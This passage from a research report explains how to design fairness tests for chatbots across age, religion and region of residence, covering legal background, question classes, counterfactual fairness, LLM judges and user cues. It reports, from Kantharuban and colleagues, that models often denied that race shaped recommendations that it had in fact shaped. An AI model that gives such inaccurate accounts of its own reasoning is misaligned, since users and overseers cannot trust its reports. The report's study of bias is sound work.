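| EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, Article 21 | Yes | Yes | Ethnic origin; nationality within limits | Not named |
| Constitution of India, Article 15 | Not named | Yes | Place of birth | Not named |
| French anti-discrimination law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, since 2014 |

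These laws bind different parties. The EU Charter, for example, applies to EU institutions and to member states when they apply EU law, while Title VII applies to employers. A difference between two chatbot answers isn't automatically illegal under any of these laws. But the laws show which kinds of unequal treatment lawmakers have considered serious, and all five include religion.

UK law protects age less strongly than other traits. Under the Equality Act, age is the only trait for which an organisation can justify direct discrimination by showing that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The Act's rules on services also don't protect under-18s from age discrimination. Law and medicine both allow more distinctions by age than by race, which makes it harder for a researcher to say which differences in a chatbot's answers count as bias. This may be one reason researchers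 choose to test other traits.

A legal explanation fits place of residence best, since four of the five texts leave it out. Article 16 of India's constitution does name residence, but only for public employment. France adopted its rule mainly in response to discrimination against people from poor neighbourhoods, so the rule concerns where in France someone lives more than which country or continent they live in.

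Privacy law might also discourage researchers from collecting data on religion. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveals religious beliefs unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. This could help explain why chat datasets rarely include religion, because a company can't add it to its logs as easily as a user's age, whereas a study with volunteers can ask for consent. But the same rule covers racial and ethnic origin and doesn't cover age or gender, so if it determined what researchers test, they would test age far more often than race.

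### Whether gender and race should come first

Some of the imbalance is defensible. Tonneau and colleagues chose health, salary and legal questions because earlier research had documented racial and gender disparities in these areas, in decisions by both people and algorithms. Language models learn from text produced in the same societies, and early ones completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". Gender groups are also very large, so even a small bias affects many people, and a test can detect it with fewer participants than it would need for a small religious minority.

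This is a good reason to test gender and race first, but a weaker reason to leave out other traits. Religious discrimination has a long history too, and in India there is as much reason to prioritize caste and religion as there is to prioritize race in the United States. Everyone has an age and lives somewhere, so age and region aren't minority concerns either. Adding religion, age and region to a test that states the user's traits would take little extra work.

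Researchers sometimes treat gender as a stand-in for other axes of bias. Ghosh and Wilson found papers that used gender as an example and either argued that the results also applied to other biases or left those biases to future work. Eloundou and colleagues similarly suggest that bias linked to names may correlate with biases that are harder to measure. Ghosh and Wilson warn that using gender as a stand-in can lead to "fairness gerrymandering", in which a system is fair on one or a few axes but biased on others.

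The Oxford results on legal questions support the warning. Kearney and colleagues found a consistent bias by ethnicity only in Qwen3, and a bias by gender only in Llama 3, which gave favourable answers more often to women and non-binary users than to men. Testing only gender or only ethnicity would have missed one model's bias.

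## Choosing questions whose answers should not depend on the user

Many everyday questions have answers that should change with the user's age or country, but few have answers that should change with race, so a test that adds age or country needs more carefully chosen questions. For example, bowel cancer screening programmes are for people in certain age ranges, so a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old should get different answers about them.

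In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and classed 32 as tests on which a model does well by ignoring differences between groups. One benchmark is based on the assumption that people should be equally willing to date someone of any age.

### Three classes of question

For a given trait, a question is *dependent* if the correct answer differs between groups, *optional* if some users might want an answer tailored to the trait, and *independent* if everyone should get the same answer. Here is one example of each for three axes:

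| Axis | Dependent | Optional | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Am I due for bowel cancer screening? | What could I do for my birthday? | What starting salary should I ask for, given this job and my experience? |
| Religion | Can my employer make me take off my head covering? | What should I cook this weekend? | Do I qualify for this benefit, given my income and family size? |
| Region of residence | How much notice must my landlord give before raising my rent? | Which novels should I read next? | Is climate change making extreme weather more frequent? |

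The answer to the question about head coverings depends on religion because US employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a shop bans its staff from wearing anything on their heads. The shop can refuse to allow a baseball cap but must accommodate a hijab.

Recipes are a typical optional case. A user who asks for halal or kosher recipes should get them, whatever their religion. Someone who mentions a synagogue and later in the chat asks what to cook this weekend hasn't asked for either.

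A researcher can sort questions as follows:

1. Take one question and one axis at a time. The rent question depends on where the user lives, but not on where they were born or what they believe.
2. Ask whether a law, an official rule, or medical or scientific knowledge makes the correct answer depend on the trait. If so, the question is dependent. Write down the source, because laws and guidelines change.
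3. If not, ask whether the question is about taste or way of life, so that a reasonable user might want the trait taken into account. If so, it is optional.
4. Treat the remaining questions as independent. If reviewers disagree about one, leave it out of the bias score.

When the right answer depends on a fact about the user, stating that fact in the question can remove the dependence. Kearney and colleagues did this with their legal questions. One begins "I live in Seattle, Washington" and then asks about a rent increase, so the model has no reason to consider other clues to the user's region.

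A question that states facts about the user can conflict with the chat before it. One of the benefits questions is about Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, and the user says in it that they are under 65. If this question follows a real chat by a 70-year-old, the prompt may contradict itself. The question is therefore poor for testing age, though it is fine for testing religion.

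Some questions should have the same answer for every user under one reading but not under another. "What salary should I ask for?" could mean "What would be fair for this work?" or "What are employers likely to pay someone like me?" If employers pay older applicants less, an accurate answer to the question about likely pay would depend on the user's age. Wang and colleagues separate descriptive tests, which have factual answers, from normative tests, which rest on values, and argue that researchers should state the values behind a normative test. Researchers who use the salary question as a normative test should state that they think equally qualified people should get the same advice.

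Questions whose answers should depend on the user are still useful as a check, because a model that ignored its users completely would get a perfect score on the others. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o scored at least 0.97 out of 1 on two older fairness benchmarks, but rarely above 0.75 on new ones that also included justified differences. Instructions to be unbiased nearly always made models worse at recognising such differences. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. The questions were about groups, not from users who belonged to them, but a fix for first-person bias could have the same side effect.

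### Counterfactual fairness and its limits

The usual standard for independent questions is counterfactual fairness. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision about a person fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. In simplified notation:

P(Ŷₐ = y | x, a) = P(Ŷₐ′ = y | x, a)

Here a is the user's actual group, a′ is another group, and x is everything else known about the user. Ŷₐ is the model's answer to the user, and Ŷₐ′ is the answer it would have given if the user had belonged to the other group. The two probabilities must be equal for every possible answer y.

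Swapping "I am 25" for "I am 70" is a simple way to apply this standard, but it tests only part of it. Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers tend to prefer them. Suppose people of one race also like red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else. The insurer never looks at race, but it overcharges these people. Under the full standard, this pricing is unfair because changing someone's race also changes whatever their race influences, including the colour of their car.

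Chats about pets may work like red cars if users' region influences what they talk about and the topic influences the advice they get. A model could then pass a test that changes only the user's stated region but still fail the full definition, because a European user would have talked about something else had they lived elsewhere. Tests with real conversation histories can detect this kind of unfairness.

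There is also a philosophical objection. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) argue that we often cannot change a social category such as race, even in imagination, and keep the rest of the person the same. Someone has to decide what to hold fixed, and different decisions can lead to contradictory verdicts.

Changing the user's age can cause a similar problem. If a salary question mentions three years of work experience and the user's age changes from 25 to 65, about four decades of the older user's life are left unexplained. The model may answer differently because of that gap rather than because of age itself. The swap still shows how the model responds to the words, but it is less clear how a fair adviser would have answered.

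Counterfactual fairness is also stricter than requiring equal averages. Silva (2024) explains in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that it applies to individuals, whereas demographic parity only compares groups. A model with a bias score of zero can therefore still be counterfactually unfair.

Answers can be the same for every user and still be bad. A model that output the same advice to stay at home for everyone with chest pain would be counterfactually fair, so a fairness test can't replace a test of accuracy.

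### The dispute over personalization

People disagree most about optional questions. Some argue that tailoring answers to users' backgrounds serves them, because background often affects what people want. Others argue that tailoring applies a group stereotype to an individual who may not fit it.

In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a user reveals an identity without asking for a tailored answer. They generated about 120,000 requests for advice on American universities or neighbourhoods and sent them to seven models. Some requests included "keep in mind, I am Black" or the equivalent for another group, which the researchers treated as a request to take race into account. Others only mentioned something associated with a group, such as volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities, or were written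 in a dialect. A baseline set gave no indication of the user's identity.

The researchers then looked up what share of the people at each recommended university or neighbourhood were of the user's race. Explicit statements raised this share strongly for every group except White users. Passing mentions also raised it consistently, though by less. Dialect had a minimal effect that was only occasionally significant.

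They also asked each model whether race had influenced its recommendations. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered yes to Black users, the neighbourhoods it had recommended were 36.5% Black on average. When it answered no, they were 17.1% Black, compared with 12.5% for users who had revealed nothing. For non-White users, every model's recommendations differed from the baseline even when the model answered no. Users therefore can't rely on a chatbot to tell them whether it has stereotyped them.

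In the study by Kantharuban and colleagues, White users got similar recommendations whether or not they revealed their race, while other users had to reveal theirs to be recommended places with more people of their own race. The researchers conclude that removing identity from a prompt doesn't make the answer neutral, because the default already suits White users best. This is a good argument against assuming that an untailored answer is fair. But it relies on the idea that people want to live or study among others of their own race, which critics of tailoring say a chatbot shouldn't assume.

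The case against tailoring is strongest when the user hasn't asked for it. Anyone can volunteer for a charity or like Japanese films, so the model may infer the wrong identity. Even a correct inference can limit someone's choices. American lenders and landlords have a long history of keeping minorities out of certain areas, and a chatbot that steers Black users towards Black neighbourhoods could reinforce the resulting segregation. Explicit requests can also lead to narrow advice. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to users who said they were Black contained only 7.8% of the Black population of the cities in the study.

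Kantharuban and colleagues say models should tailor answers only when the user wants it, and should tell the user when they do. A test can apply this rule by asking each optional question in three ways. For religion, a user could ask for dinner ideas, ask for them after mentioning that they just came back from the mosque, or ask for halal dinner ideas. If the answer changes when the user only mentions the mosque, the model has tailored it without being asked, and researchers should report this separately from bias on independent questions. Such tailoring isn't always harmful. Leaving out pork is a reasonable guess that does little harm if it's wrong, but steering someone away from a university could affect the rest of their life.

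The study covered only race in the United States, so it can't show how often models do this with religion, age or region.

### Who should check the questions

Experts can catch questions whose answers should depend on the user that a researcher would miss. A doctor checked Kearney and colleagues' medical prompts and labelled those whose answers should vary with the user's identity. The researchers report no similar review by a lawyer. Wang and colleagues had an author with legal training collect 66 situations from case law for the legal part of their benchmark, and they state the date up to which the law applies.

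One reviewer may not be enough to decide whether an answer should depend on the user. Doctors often take a new headache more seriously in an older patient, so some people would dispute that the answer to "I have had a headache for two days" should be the same at any age. That objection doesn't justify the results for Llama 3 and Qwen3, which told older users to see a doctor less often, because extra caution would have had the opposite effect.

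A language model can help with a first sort of the questions if sorting is given to it as a separate task. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, had ten models first decide whether a situation called for treating groups differently, then answer the question. Of the five methods they compared, this one was best at recognising justified differences in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. They think models asked to do both at once tend to treat groups equally because that is easier than deciding whether a difference is justified. But the models still made mistakes when making that decision separately, so people should check the results.

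### Questions on which the model is unsure

Researchers also have to choose which independent questions to ask. Borderline questions, like the medical and legal ones in the Oxford benchmark, make differences easier to find. One can measure how unsure a model is about a yes/no question by the entropy of its answer:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the probability of a yes. Entropy is highest, at 1, when p is 50%, and is only 0.14 when p is 98%.

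Suppose an earlier chat raises the log-odds of a yes by 0.4. A probability of 50% then rises to 60%, and a tenth of users would get a different answer, while a probability of 98% rises only to 98.7%. A set of questions near 50% will therefore produce far more visible differences than ordinary use.

Kearney and colleagues selected their borderline questions separately for each model, so Llama 3 and Qwen3 sometimes answered different questions about the same symptoms. This may partly explain why Llama 3 was more sensitive on medical questions.

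Selecting uncertain questions is a good way to find where a model can go wrong without running thousands of prompts that reveal nothing, but it can't show how often users are affected. To measure that, researchers need a random sample of real questions, and they should report the two results separately. OpenAI's method of dividing the result on difficult prompts by ten is a shortcut that works only if the ratio between the two results stays the same from model to model.

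### Yes/no answers and open-ended answers

Kearney and colleagues limited answers to yes, no or a salary figure to keep scoring simple and costs low. A computer can score millions of yes/no replies without interpreting them. The researchers suggest that later studies use open-ended questions.

But a yes/no format leaves out much of what a user would read. Two people may both learn that they don't need to see a doctor, while only one gets a list of warning signs. The format also prevents the model from explaining that the evidence is mixed, which would often be the best reply to a question such as whether school vouchers improve results.

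*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that a yes/no test would miss. A user starting a company with two others asks for an email proposing a fair split of the shares. When the user was a man, Grok 4's proposal gave him 40% and final authority over major decisions, but when the user was a woman, it proposed 33% each and put more emphasis on collaboration.

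### Generating open-ended questions

Staab and colleagues used language models to search for such questions. One model, GPT-5 mini, writes a question with a slot for the user's sex, race or religion. A second model answers it three times for each group, for example three times each for a Christian, Muslim, Hindu and Jewish user. GPT-5 mini then acts as the judge and compares all the answers together. It gives four scores:

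- **Bias:** how strongly the answers differ in a biased way, from 1 to 5.
- **Relevance:** how far the question itself calls for a difference, from 1 to 5.
- **Acknowledgement:** how far the answers openly discuss bias instead of simply showing it, from 1 to 5.
- **Refusal:** whether the difference arises because the model refused to answer for one group, from 0 to 1.

The program combines them into one number, which the researchers call fitness:

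fitness = bias × (6 − relevance)/5 × (6 − acknowledgement)/5 × (1 − refusal/2)

If the bias score is 4, the relevance and acknowledgement scores are both 1, and there is no refusal, the fitness is 4. If the question asks for health information specific to one group, so that relevance is 5, the fitness drops to 0.8, which is below the 1.8 cutoff used for keeping questions on race or religion. Scoring relevance serves the same purpose as sorting questions into classes, except that a model does the sorting.

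The program keeps the questions that pass, rewrites or replaces others, and spends more of the next round on topics that have worked well. It ran for up to 20 rounds of about 200 questions on each of several smaller models. The researchers then removed repetitive and badly written questions by hand, which left 145 questions on sex, 128 on race and 134 on religion. The study did not cover age or region.

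These questions are far from typical. The search went through about 8,140 questions on religion to find 247 for the researchers to review. None of the ten starting questions had passed.

The researchers tested the final set of questions on nine larger models that had not been used in the search. On the judge's bias scale, where 1 means no bias, the nine models averaged 1.75 for race, 1.69 for sex and 1.62 for religion. Religion had the lowest score in seven of the nine models, though some of the gaps were tiny, and the highest in DeepSeek V3.1. When names replaced stated traits, average fitness fell by about 40% across all models and axes.

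These scores don't show that religion matters less than race or sex, because the three sets of questions are not equivalent. The cutoff for sex was only 1.4, which let in weaker questions. The researchers also told the program not to ask about food when testing religion, because smaller models repeatedly answered as if Christians don't eat pork, and such questions were displacing other topics. Leaving them out made the set more varied but removed a common religious stereotype from the test. Religion and race also had four groups each, compared with two for sex, which gives the judge more chances to find a difference.

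Most of the religious bias consisted of faith-related language that the user hadn't asked for. Some answers assumed prayer times or a kosher or halal diet. In real life, someone who writes "I'm Muslim" when asking for a work email may want the model to take it into account, so stating a religion can make a question whose answer should not depend on it look like one whose answer may. Some prompts avoid this by telling the model not to mention religion. Models sometimes mentioned it anyway, which Staab and colleagues regard as partly a failure to follow instructions.

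### How reliable the judge is

To check the judge, Staab and colleagues recruited 75 people online to rate the same answers. Each person also got two identical summaries as an attention check, and 26 people failed to rate them the same. The researchers excluded these 26 and two others whose ratings hardly varied, which left 47.

These people often disagreed. When several rated the same question, their scores had an average standard deviation of 0.8 on the five-point scale. The judge differed from individual people about as much as they differed from each other, and its scores were generally higher when theirs were. The judge is therefore reasonable to use for averages over many questions, but not for deciding whether one answer is biased.

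Even this is weaker support than it seems, because the raters never saw the full answers. Another model summarised them in about six bullet points per group, since they often ran to hundreds of words. The summaries lost some differences in style and phrasing, which are among the main reasons for using open-ended questions. As a further check, Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers on sex again and gave similar scores, but two models can miss the same things.

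Three answers per group is also a small sample, so some of the differences the judge reports will be due to chance. Researchers can estimate how many by giving the judge two sets of answers written for the same group and counting how often it still reports a difference.

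## Choosing how the model learns who the user is

Once the questions are ready, a researcher has to decide how the model will learn that the user is 70, Muslim or from Kenya. Writing it in the prompt is easiest, but many real users never mention such things. In some tests, the choice also determined which of two groups the model favoured, even though the questions were the same.

### Seven kinds of cue

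| Cue | Sample prompt |
|---|---|
| Statement by the user | "I am 70 years old. I have had a headache for two days. Should I go to the doctor?" |
| Note in the system prompt or memory | The note "The user is Muslim", followed by the headache question |
| Name | The note "The user's name is Ibrahim", followed by the question |
| Dialect | "I been having tremors for a week" instead of "I have had tremors for a week" |
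| Real conversation history | A PRISM participant's chat about why cats are so cool, followed by the question |
| Synthetic history | A chat that a language model wrote in the role of a 70-year-old, followed by the question |
| Location data | The line "User location: Nairobi, Kenya", followed by the question |

A statement by the user is the most precise cue, and people do state their age when they ask about their health. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, analysed 179,057 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. About 21% contained personal health information, and in two fifths of those (about 8% of all the conversations) the main disclosure was the user's age, gender or job. One example, with details changed for privacy, begins "As a 68-year-old retired woman", which also gives the model her gender and work status.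 "I am 68" would give only her age but may be less natural. Only nine participants were 55 or over, so the study can't show how often older people mention their age.

Statements about religion seem to be much rarer. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to look for sensitive topics in 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models. Politics and religion together came up in 0.7% of them. The paper's example is a question about how to overthrow North Korea's leader, which doesn't reveal the user's religion, so the share of users who mentioned their own religion was probably even smaller.

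Users mention places far more often. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of chats donated by 300 regular users, locations were the most common kind of personal data and appeared in 12.9% of turns. Some of these were probably places where the user doesn't live, such as holiday destinations, and the figure doesn't separate birthplaces from current homes.

A statement can also look like a request for a tailored answer. A note in memory avoids this problem, because the user usually hasn't asked the chatbot to save it. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users' accounts and found that ChatGPT had saved 96% of them without being asked. Zaman and Hoque found almost the same share, 95%, in 7,051 entries. Of the entries related to health, 62% were mainly about the user's age, gender or job, so a note such as "The user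 is 70" is realistic.

A note about religion is less typical. Under OpenAI's policy, ChatGPT should not save sensitive details such as religion unless the user asks. The policy doesn't always work. Dash and colleagues found that 7% of entries contained data from the GDPR's specially protected categories, which include religion, though health was the most common. Both studies looked at ChatGPT's older memory system. In 2026 OpenAI introduced a new system called "dreaming", which builds up a memory from many conversations in the background, so the rates may have changed.

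Researchers who use a model through its programming interface can write any note into the prompt. Getting the ChatGPT app to save a note to memory is harder. For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), a study of how ChatGPT answers users with different politics, researchers repeated statements up to ten times without ChatGPT saving any of them. They then tried longer conversations, and in one case ChatGPT saved a note after eight prompts. Custom instructions are simpler to use. Eloundou and colleagues found that the gender bias they measured through custom instructions correlated at 0.97 with the bias measured through memory, although the rates differed.

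Names are also common in memory, where "User's name is", followed by the name, was the most frequent single entry when Eloundou and colleagues did their study. But a model can infer several traits from one name. Tonneau and colleagues took names from three published lists that link first names to race. One list of names for Black men includes Mohammad, Abdul and Omar, and one for White men includes Avrohom, Binyomin and Yitzchok, so comparing Black and White names from these lists partly compares Muslim and Jewish names. To link names to age, Weeber and colleagues used the average age of North Carolina voters with each name, but a name with an average age of 60 can still belong to many 30-year-olds.

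Dialect differs from the other cues because it changes the question itself. Tonneau and colleagues used GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, to translate their questions into African American English. A native speaker checked all 546 phrases used to build the questions and corrected two. Dialect also varies with formality and place, and as they point out, not all Black Americans speak African American English and not all of its speakers are Black. Dialect could be a natural cue for region, since Nigerian, Indian and Scottish English can differ in writing as well as in speech.

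A real conversation history is the most common cue, because every message after the first has one. The conversations in *Bowling with ChatGPT* averaged six turns, so about five in six messages came with some history. A real history is also the least controlled cue. In Tonneau and colleagues' prompts, adding a PRISM chat raised the average length from 42 words to 182. The earlier chatbot, not the user, wrote much of the added text.

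A single chat may also reveal little about the user. Neplenbroek and colleagues had a strong model guess users' age and religion from single PRISM chats, and it did no better than always guessing the largest group. Longer histories reveal more, at least about region. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) covers 1,057 users from four countries. Guesses of a user's country were 59% accurate when based on the first 5% of the user's ChatGPT history and about 80% accurate when based on most of it. Tests that use one PRISM chat per prompt may therefore understate what a chatbot with a long memory could infer about a user.

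Synthetic histories never occur in real use, but they can fill gaps in datasets such as PRISM, where Hindus are rare. A language model can write as many chats in the role of a Hindu user as a researcher wants. But it writes what it associates with Hindus, so the test can end up measuring how one model responds to another model's stereotypes. Weeber and colleagues cite research in which personas written by language models overused racial markers and culturally coded language. In their own tests, synthetic chats were among the cues that changed answers most compared with giving no cue.

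Location data can indicate where a user lives, but not their age or religion. WildChat's records include each user's country, so a chat service can know roughly where someone is. The model may not see this information, so a tester should check whether the product passes it on. Someone who is on holiday, or using software that hides their location, will appear to live somewhere else.

The table below rates how well each cue conveys the traits. The ratings are judgements based on this evidence, and no single study has measured all the cues.

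| Cue | Age | Religion | Region of origin | Region of residence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement or note | Exact | Exact | Exact | Exact |
| Name | Weak | Good for some names | Good for some names | Very weak |
| Dialect | Weak | Weak | Good for some varieties | Moderate |
| One real chat | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak, unless the user mentions a place |
| Synthetic chat | Clear but often stereotyped | Clear but often stereotyped | Clear but often stereotyped | Clear but often stereotyped |
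| Location data | None | None | None | Good, except for travellers |

### When cues for the same group disagree

Researchers often choose one cue and treat the result as a measure of the model's bias towards a group. This is valid only if other cues would lead to the same conclusion. Tonneau and colleagues tested this with four kinds of cue for Black and White men and women in the United States: names, dialect (used only for race), real chats, and notes such as "User is a Black male".

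The researchers started with 501 health, salary and legal questions from the Oxford benchmark and recombined their parts, such as symptoms, job profiles and cities, into 14,440 questions. Adding cues about the user produced 14.8 million prompts. The three models tested were Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2.

For each question, they subtracted the model's average answer without a cue from its average answer with one. This gives each cue a list of shifts, one per question. If the name Tyrone makes a model more likely to recommend seeing a doctor for weight loss and less likely to recommend it for bruising, and the note "User is a Black male" does the same, the two lists will correlate strongly.

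| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same group, names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Same group, real chats from different datasets | 0.92 |
| Same group, names and explicit notes | 0.84 |
| Same group, real chats and other kinds of cue | About 0.7 |
| Same group, dialect and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |
| **Same group, different kinds of cue overall** | **0.66** |
| **Black and White users, same cue** | **0.98** |

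The last two rows show the main result. A note about a Black user and a note about a White user changed the answers in nearly the same way, while a note about one Black user and a chat from another changed them in quite different ways. So the kind of cue affected the pattern of answers more than the group did. Neplenbroek and colleagues found something similar with real chats. Putting any chat before a question changed the average answer much more than switching from one group's chats to another's.

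A correlation of 0.98 doesn't rule out bias, though. Correlation ignores a shift that is the same on every question. If a model recommended $3,000 less to Black users for every job, the two lists would still correlate perfectly. Tonneau and colleagues therefore also compared the averages directly:

outcome ratio = average outcome for Black users ÷ average outcome for White users

The outcome is the recommended salary or the share of yes answers. A ratio above 1 means Black users got higher salary recommendations or more yes answers, and a ratio below 1 means the opposite. Three models and three subjects make nine combinations, each with a ratio for every cue.

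In eight of the nine combinations, at least two cues led to opposite conclusions about which race came out ahead, with 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap. The count was the same for gender. Chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain this. When Tonneau and colleagues repeated a sample of the GPT-5.2 prompts five times, the averages varied 5 to 18 times more from cue to cue than from run to run.

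OLMo 2's salary advice has the widest range. Its recommendations were 8% lower when the question was in African American English than when it was in standard English, but with another cue they were slightly higher for Black users than for White users. On a salary of $100,000, a researcher could report a penalty of $8,000 or a small advantage, depending on the cue. Most of the reversals involve much smaller differences. Across all nine combinations, the race ratios lay between 0.92 and 1.08, and several ranges were only a few percentage points wide. The dialect comparison also has a different baseline, because standard English does not mark a user as White the way a name or a note can.

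A test with a single cue can point in the opposite direction from most other cues. For each combination, Tonneau and colleagues took the direction that most cues agreed on, then counted the cues that disagreed. Cues disagreed with the majority in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. Dialect did so in six of the nine combinations for race and real chats in five, while names rarely did.

This doesn't make names the most accurate cue, because three of the seven or eight ratios in each combination come from lists of names that behave almost identically, and so names help decide what the majority is. Real chats are closer to ordinary use and may be the better guide even when they disagree with the majority. Since nobody knows the true direction, the 32.4% is best read as the rate at which one cue contradicts the others.

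### Statements, chats and names in a wider set of tasks

Weeber and colleagues found correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between their six cues, much higher than those Tonneau and colleagues found. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves, while Tonneau and colleagues correlated the shifts that the cues caused. Differences between questions are enough to make answers correlate strongly. For example, a model may well recommend a higher salary for a software engineer than for a museum education coordinator, whatever it knows about the user.

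The two studies agree when the question is whether groups differ. Statements in the user's message produced significant differences in 20 of Weeber and colleagues' 24 combinations, compared with 9 for real chats and 1 for names in the system prompt. The significance threshold was 1%, so the single result for names could easily be due to chance.

The differences between groups in real chats also mostly didn't match those from other cues. Real chats made a significant difference in 9 combinations, and another cue led to exactly the same differences between groups in only 2 of them, a different cue each time. Of the 15 combinations in which real chats made no significant difference, 12 had a difference with at least one other cue. A test that uses only statements would therefore report many differences that may not arise in an ordinary chat, and could be wrong about which groups differ when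 a difference does arise. The small number of real chats probably explains some of this disagreement.

The direction of the differences between groups could also change. Real and synthetic chats often led to higher scores for Black users than for White users, but explicit statements reversed this when the models judged Reddit disputes or wrote about political issues. Some age effects also depended on the cue.

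The same kind of information about the user had a stronger effect in the user's message than in the system prompt, perhaps because the message comes later, closer to the question. Weeber and colleagues note that an earlier study found more bias with the system prompt, so a tester can't assume which position will show more bias.

Neither study varied religion or region, so we can only infer that cues for a Muslim user or a user from Kenya would disagree in the same way. The inference is reasonable because, whatever the trait, a chat adds length, topics and a chatbot's replies to the prompt, and a statement may look like a request for tailoring whether it mentions race or religion. But the size of the disagreement could be quite different, because a stated country can change which currency or law applies, and a stated race normally doesn't.

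### Which cues to use for each axis

A good set includes a precise cue, so that the researcher knows what the model was responding to, and a realistic one, so that the result has some bearing on ordinary use. For these axes, that means the following:

| Axis | Main cues | Useful additions | Poor cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Age in the user's message; age in a memory note; real chats | Synthetic chats | Names |
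| Religion | Religion in a memory note; a passing mention in an earlier message; real chats where the groups are large enough | A direct statement; names | Location data |
| Region of origin | A statement or note that gives both origin and residence; real chats | Names; regional varieties of English | Location data |
| Region of residence | A statement or note; location data, if the product uses it; real chats | Regional varieties of English | Names |

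Users often tell chatbots their age, so a direct statement of age should be one of the main cues. A direct statement of religion should only supplement other cues, because people rarely announce their religion to a chatbot and a model may take the statement as a request to tailor its answer. Religion is more likely to come up in passing, as in a message about choir practice at church. PRISM has enough Christian and non-religious participants for a test with real chats but few Muslims or Jews, so results for smaller religious groups will depend mostly on notes about the user and passing mentions.

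A cue for region of origin also needs to say where the user lives now. If a user writes only "I'm from Kenya", the model may assume that they still live there and could change its answer for that reason. "I grew up in Kenya and live in Germany" removes the ambiguity. Adding a name is riskier for region than for religion, because someone born in Berlin to Kenyan parents may have a Kenyan name.

Each cue also needs several versions. Weeber and colleagues used five wordings for each statement, including "I am 27 years old" and "My age is 27", so that one odd phrase would not decide the result. A neutral note of similar length, such as "The user prefers short answers in plain English", is also worth adding to measure how much of any shift comes from simply having a note in the prompt.

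The report should give the results for each cue separately. Suppose a chatbot tells older users to see a doctor 6 percentage points more often than younger users when they state their age, 3 points more often when the age is in a memory note, and 3 points less often when the cue is real chats. The average, 2 points more often, doesn't describe any of the three situations. It would also change if the researcher ran more prompts with one cue than with another. Tonneau and colleagues recommend giving the result for each cue along with the range across cues, which here runs from 3 points less often to 6 points more often.

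## Testing for age

Studies conflict on whether chatbots treat older or younger users better. Kearney and colleagues put real chats before their questions and found that models advised older users to see a doctor less often, recommended lower salaries to them and gave them more conservative answers. When Neplenbroek and colleagues repeated the test with other models, the models recommended slightly lower salaries to younger users. Weeber and colleagues stated the user's age outright and found that models recommended much higher salaries to older users and advised them to seek care more often.

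### What happens when the user states an age

The table shows how the answers to users aged 55 and over differed from those to users aged 18 to 34 in the tests by Weeber and colleagues, averaged over seven models. Bold figures are statistically significant.

| Cue | Recommended salary | Advice to seek care (percentage points) | Told they qualify for benefits (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
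| Age in the user's message | **+$7,849** | **+13.1** | **+3.9** |
| Age in the system prompt | **+$5,286** | **+10.5** | +0.2 |
| Real chat | −$177 | +0.3 | −1.0 |
| Synthetic chat | +$276 | **−1.6** | +0.3 |
| Name in the user's message | +$58 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| Name in the system prompt | +$78 | +0.8 | +0.2 |

The paper's text gives the salary difference as up to $5,000, but its detailed results show a larger difference for both ways of stating the age. No other cue had an effect of similar size.

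Weeber and colleagues suggest that models may assume older people have more work experience and more health problems. The results for the middle age group fit this explanation, since careers tend to advance fastest in the first decades, while health risks rise later. With the age in the user's message, $5,694 of the salary difference was between the 18–34 and 35–54 groups, and only $2,155 was between the 35–54 and 55-and-over groups. For medical advice, the gap was larger between the older two groups (8.4 points) than between the younger two (4.8 points).

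The salary questions already state the user's experience, so a model that adds more experience because the user is 60 is ignoring what the user wrote. The difference in the medical answers is harder to judge because some extra caution is reasonable at 60.

These results are consistent with the Oxford ones, because a model given the statement "I am 60" has different information from a model given a 60-year-old's chat about the news. Models are poor at guessing age from a single chat, so the differences in the Oxford study probably reflect what older people wrote more than their age.

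### Why the tests with real chats disagree

The conflict between the Oxford study and its reproduction is harder to resolve, since both used PRISM. A difference in scoring can't be the cause, because both collected salary figures in the same way.

The two results might differ because Kearney and colleagues controlled for ethnicity when they tested age, and Neplenbroek and colleagues did not. In the Oxford study, non-White users got lower salary recommendations. If PRISM's younger participants are less often White than its older ones, a comparison that didn't control for ethnicity would make young users look worse off, even if being young made no difference or helped them.

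The choice of age groups could also matter. In the real chats that Weeber and colleagues used, salaries were highest for the middle group, by $489 over the youngest users and $666 over the oldest. This is weak evidence, because only the $666 difference was significant and each group had just five chats. But if salaries do peak in the middle group, researchers could correctly report that either young or old users get less, depending on which age groups they compare.

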